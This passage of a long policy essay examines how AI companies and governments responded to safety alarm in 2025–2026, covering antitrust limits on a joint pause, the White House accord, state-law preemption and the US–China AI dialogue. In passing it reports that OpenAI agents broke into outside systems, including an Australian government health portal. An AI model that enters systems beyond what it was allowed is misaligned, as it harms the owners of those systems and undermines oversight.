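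Campaigners may still have influenced the employees. People who work on AI read the same warnings as everyone else, and the public was already hostile to the industry. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Coxon's resignation had made worry about safety mainstream, so Amodei could expect a good reception. If so, the campaigners' effect was mostly indirect, and nobody has published private records that would show how large it was.

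There is less evidence that the companies were motivated by fear of liability. A company that causes a disaster could face enormous claims, but Trout points out that firms without enough assets to pay for the harm they cause have less to fear from a lawsuit, because bankruptcy limits their losses. Liability is therefore a weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent ordinary accidents. A damaged reputation could hurt the companies much sooner, particularly if they are trying to sell shares.

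Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first step towards selling shares to the public. The sale gave Anthropic a reason to look responsible, but also a reason not to slow down, since investors would be paying for growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's pace might protect the leader's position, in which case Anthropic would lose less from the proposal than a company trying to catch up.

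This suspicion explains OpenAI's support less well, unless both companies expected to stay ahead of the rest. It also does not explain why Anthropic would admit outsiders who could publish embarrassing findings just before a share sale. Most likely, the incident and the employees prompted the pledges, and commercial interests affected which kinds of restraint the companies were willing to offer.

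### Why competition law restrains a pact to slow down

Many campaigners want all leading developers to slow down together, because a company that stops alone may just lose its place to a less careful rival. But this would be an agreement among competitors to limit what they develop and sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade.

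Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thinks a court could put a joint pause in this category. He applies the law to versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would stop work on similar models.

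| Design | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |

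The kind of pact that is safest legally is also the least likely to hold. If each company would slow down whenever it was sure the others would, they face a stag hunt, and evaluators who confirm that the others have slowed may be enough. If a company would rather keep going while its rivals slow down, the pact also needs penalties. Promises, inspections and penalties make a pact more reliable, but they are also evidence in court that competitors made an agreement.

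A safety motive might not protect these agreements from antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. There are good reasons to distrust such arguments. The public can suffer badly when rivals decide together which kinds of competition are harmful, as cigarette companies did in 1953 when they agreed not to compete over health.

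Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products. Even so, a company that expected to win could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, filed within days of Amodei's essay, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers. Public statements supporting the same idea do not by themselves prove an agreement, but they are the kind of evidence that worries company lawyers.

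### The dispute over an exemption

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver for that. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because discussing hazards carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing when to release a model. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request, in which AI companies approached Congress and regulators about protection for a coordinated slowdown.

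Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law with the Justice Department, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection. Hanley and Rao went further, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

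AI companies had little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024. The FTC and the Justice Department began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued nothing by that summer, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats if they keep prices, output and business plans out of the exchange. The statement does not clearly cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns, and the department also has a procedure for reviewing proposed collaborations in advance.

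The companies therefore probably have more freedom than the demand for an exemption implies. They can share warnings, develop common tests and admit evaluators without promising one another anything about output. The lawyer Miller also thinks existing law leaves considerable room for joint safety work (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But a firm agreement to slow down remains risky, and lawyers were still debating it in November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

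Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so campaigners who want a dependable slowdown have a legal as well as a political reason to prefer legislation to a voluntary pact.

### Whether pledges replace rules or prepare for them

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, sees the companies' cooperation as a way to avoid such legislation. In its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch accuses the companies of warning about AI attacks while paying lobbyists to weaken or block the rules that could prevent them. He argues that if the danger justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules for the companies that created it. Yew and Judge (2025) argue more generally in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety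 practices, including evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

This reading fits the cyber-defence letter fairly well, since the companies asked for public money and assistance, but it fits Anthropic's September pledge less well. Amodei called on governments to require other leading developers to admit evaluators, and in November he proposed legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei presents these rules as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. A company trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose so much of it, though a market leader might propose rules that its smaller competitors could not afford.

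Amodei argues that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Embedded evaluators could make later laws more practical by showing what inspectors need to see and which safeguards companies can maintain. A company that pays for inspection has a reason to want its rivals to pay too. But a working voluntary system can persuade officials that a law is unnecessary, as happened when American utilities offered a voluntary plan for coal ash.

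The US government's first response was closer to the coal ash case. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

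## Governments and AI companies under public alarm

The White House accord of September 2026 brought six AI companies together with an administration that had already tried to protect them from other regulators. Alarm about AI could strengthen such an alliance between a government and its country's AI companies. It could also unite governments against international rules, or lead rival governments to restrain the technology together. By late 2026 there was some evidence for each, but trade, security and party politics explain much of that evidence.

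### The attempts to override state laws

Many American AI companies want federal preemption, which would displace state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose an arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Several Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

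Supporters then failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so lasting preemption still required legislation, which Congress had not passed by the November 2026 elections.

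Campaigners probably contributed to this dispute indirectly, through the state safety bills they supported. But other state laws dealt with deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children. Companies that sell the same product in every state would have disliked fifty sets of rules even without warnings of extinction.

### How companies used the rivalry with China

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, shows how AI companies used competition with China in their submissions.

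| Company | What it wrote about rivalry | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and no "patchwork" of state rules |
| Google | Policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition | Preemption of state laws on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | Authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and a government able to test powerful models |

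Anthropic used the rivalry with China to argue for government testing, while Google used it to argue against state laws on the same kind of model. Their shared language is therefore weak evidence that they wanted the same policy, though it suggests they expected officials to listen to arguments about security. Google's request is the most closely connected to risk warnings, because it concerned the most advanced models, which SB 1047 had tried to regulate.

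Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the companies' argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that it depends on three doubtful assumptions, one of which is that a country can keep a lead gained by moving faster. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

Abiri also questions the assumption that regulation greatly slows companies down. He cites research on environmental rules, which generally found that they had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. He also thinks clear rules can reduce uncertainty about liability. The remaining assumption he questions is that a faster country is a safer one. In his view, a country that drops its safeguards makes it easier for enemies to spread disinformation and, later, for small groups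 to build biological weapons. If every country does so, all become more vulnerable.

The argument from short leads is weaker than it looks, because a small gap in test results does not measure who has more chips or can use AI better in war. A lead of a few months could also grow if AI speeds up the development of its own successors, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes. The evidence from environmental rules may not apply to AI either. Abiri has a stronger argument in asking the companies to show that a particular rule would delay them much. It is hard to see how complying with the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 would make them lose a race with China.

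### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that nobody can enforce it in court.

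Alarm probably contributed to the accord, which followed OpenAI's July incident and came less than three weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. But the accord did not require one. It might help the administration argue that state laws are unnecessary, although its published terms do not prevent states from passing them. Anthropic signed the accord even though it funds a group that opposes preemption, so signing does not show that a company supports the administration's wider policy.

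The government has also acted against AI companies' commercial interests. In November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations could rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia and data-centre operators can lose customers under such limits. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad. The administration and the companies therefore agree most readily on limiting regulation, and much less on trade.

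### American pressure on European rules

The administration has defended American companies against European regulators more consistently. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the European Union fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. Later that month the State Department barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

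Most of these quarrels were about taxes, competition and online speech, and they would have happened without alarm about AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay some requirements of the EU's AI Act, and the delay became law in 2026. American pressure may have contributed, but dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

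### The refusal to sign in Paris

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised a risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. At a later summit in Paris, in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign it.

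Britain and the United States had different reasons. The British government said the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did too little to address national security. American officials gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance's main objection in his speech at the summit was that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda.

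Some critics suspected Britain of following Washington, which British officials denied. Even if the critics were right, the two governments issued no common statement and made no commitment to each other, so this was a much weaker alliance than the nuclear powers' joint rejection of the ban treaty. Risk warnings also had little to do with their refusal to sign the Paris text, which gave catastrophe less attention than the Bletchley declaration had. A government could reject the text while taking such warnings seriously.

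In February 2026 the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a voluntary declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. That same month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, which suggests that Washington had little support for opposing international oversight.

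Trump has kept to this position. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings nevertheless claimed the participating economies had reached an important consensus on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

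The United States has recruited partners more successfully against China than against regulation. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI technology and its supply chains from theft and hostile use. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration was mostly about supply chains, but the members also planned joint work on AI security and on policies that encourage innovation. China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive "small circles" in AI.

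Within days, Australia agreed to start its own dialogue with China on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. An OpenAI agent had recently broken into an Australian government health portal, which may have made the subject more urgent there. Australia could join an American alliance over chips and still talk to China about the dangers of AI.

### What the United States and China agreed

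China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026 during their regular economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue.

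It is hard to tell why China and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI safety, because they were negotiating over other issues too. At the same summit, they extended a tariff truce and China promised to buy American coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

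The two sides' descriptions of what they agreed differed in September, and more significantly in November, when the presidents met again in Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue, a term both leaders had accepted | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose, in September | A channel for incidents, and talks on risks and benefits | The same |
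| Military AI, in November | Humans must take part in military decisions, with no autonomous "major military actions" | AI must remain under human control, with no specific limits on military systems |

The American account of the November meeting comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. VOA notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement. Bessent did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

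Trump went further than Bessent at a press conference the same day and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but gave no details of what they would require. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ describes the announcement as a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. In September, when he agreed to the incident channel, he was still reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

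### Whether the promised exchange took place

In September the White House said the U.S.-China dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). But on 8 October its spokeswoman would not say when the first meeting would take place and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

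The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that the governments had chosen 27 November. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the exchange as planned for that month. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in person on the 19th, but a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for experts working out how an alert system should operate.

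That work could take a long time. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo says a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

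These examples resemble what OpenAI's agents had already done, which is good evidence that the incidents helped motivate the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the danger of one country's agents entering the other's infrastructure. Neither government would have an obvious way to prove that it had not ordered an attack. Governments have reason to want a hotline for such cases even if they dismiss warnings about extinction.

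Campaigners may still have helped by making loss of control a familiar idea before the incidents. But they had asked for a pause or a ban, and the governments agreed only to talk and to warn each other. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gave Trump more freedom to hold the talks. If Chan is right, the talks depend partly on the race that many campaigners want to stop.

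The Trump-Xi agreement on military AI falls well short of a safety alliance. Unlike the New START nuclear treaty, it has no published limits or inspections. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

### How one warning can support both a race and restraint

A warning that AI will be extremely powerful may make governments worry that a rival will use the technology against them, or that nobody will be able to control it. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In April 2025 Xi urged Communist Party officials to master advanced chips and software and to prepare for "unprecedented risks".

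An example with invented figures shows why such a warning can have either effect. Two states choose whether to race. If only one races, it gains 4 from its lead and the other loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead. If either races, both also risk a disaster, with an expected loss of 2 each. Each state is then better off racing, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −2 instead of −6 if the other races.

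Suppose a warning now persuades both states that the expected harm from disaster is 6. Racing alone then yields −2, so each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race, because −6 is better than −10. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust. But if the warning also persuades them that a lead is worth 8, racing alone yields 2 again, and both go back to racing.

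Trump made both arguments when he announced the guardrails on 20 November. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). After the Shenzhen summit, he had said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent used danger as a reason to go faster, saying that Chinese models were behind AI cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

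Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a warning will lead states to hold back only if each has some assurance that the others will too, since a state that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. He wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development. He describes an agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let states check one another's compliance.

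Barnett thinks monitoring would be easier now than later because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. Algorithms are also improving, so developers need less computing power each year to train an equally capable model. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, other states may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore favours early action, which is also his institute's position, but the technical difficulties he describes are real.

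American chip restrictions, designed for a race with China, could make this kind of agreement harder to reach. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors will have more factories to watch. But the restrictions may slow China down in the meantime, so they do not clearly make the world less safe.

### What the November elections changed

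The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, so Trump will find it harder to pass a preemption law that leaves companies lightly regulated. Congress could still pass a compromise that creates a federal safety law in exchange for limits on state laws, but it would need Democratic votes.

Some Democrats want much more. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA quotes her as saying this "can't wait until 2027". One representative is far from a majority, and Trump could veto any ban Congress passed.

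The elections had less effect on policies the president controls himself. Voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres, but Trump told communities to let companies build them and make the companies pay. His executive order on state laws and his restrictions on chip exports did not depend on the new Congress.

Trump announced the joint guardrails 17 days after the vote, so he may have been responding to public hostility towards AI. But he and Xi had agreed on the incident channel and the dialogue before the vote. He was also under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Bessent expects Trump and Xi, who still have tariffs to settle, to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
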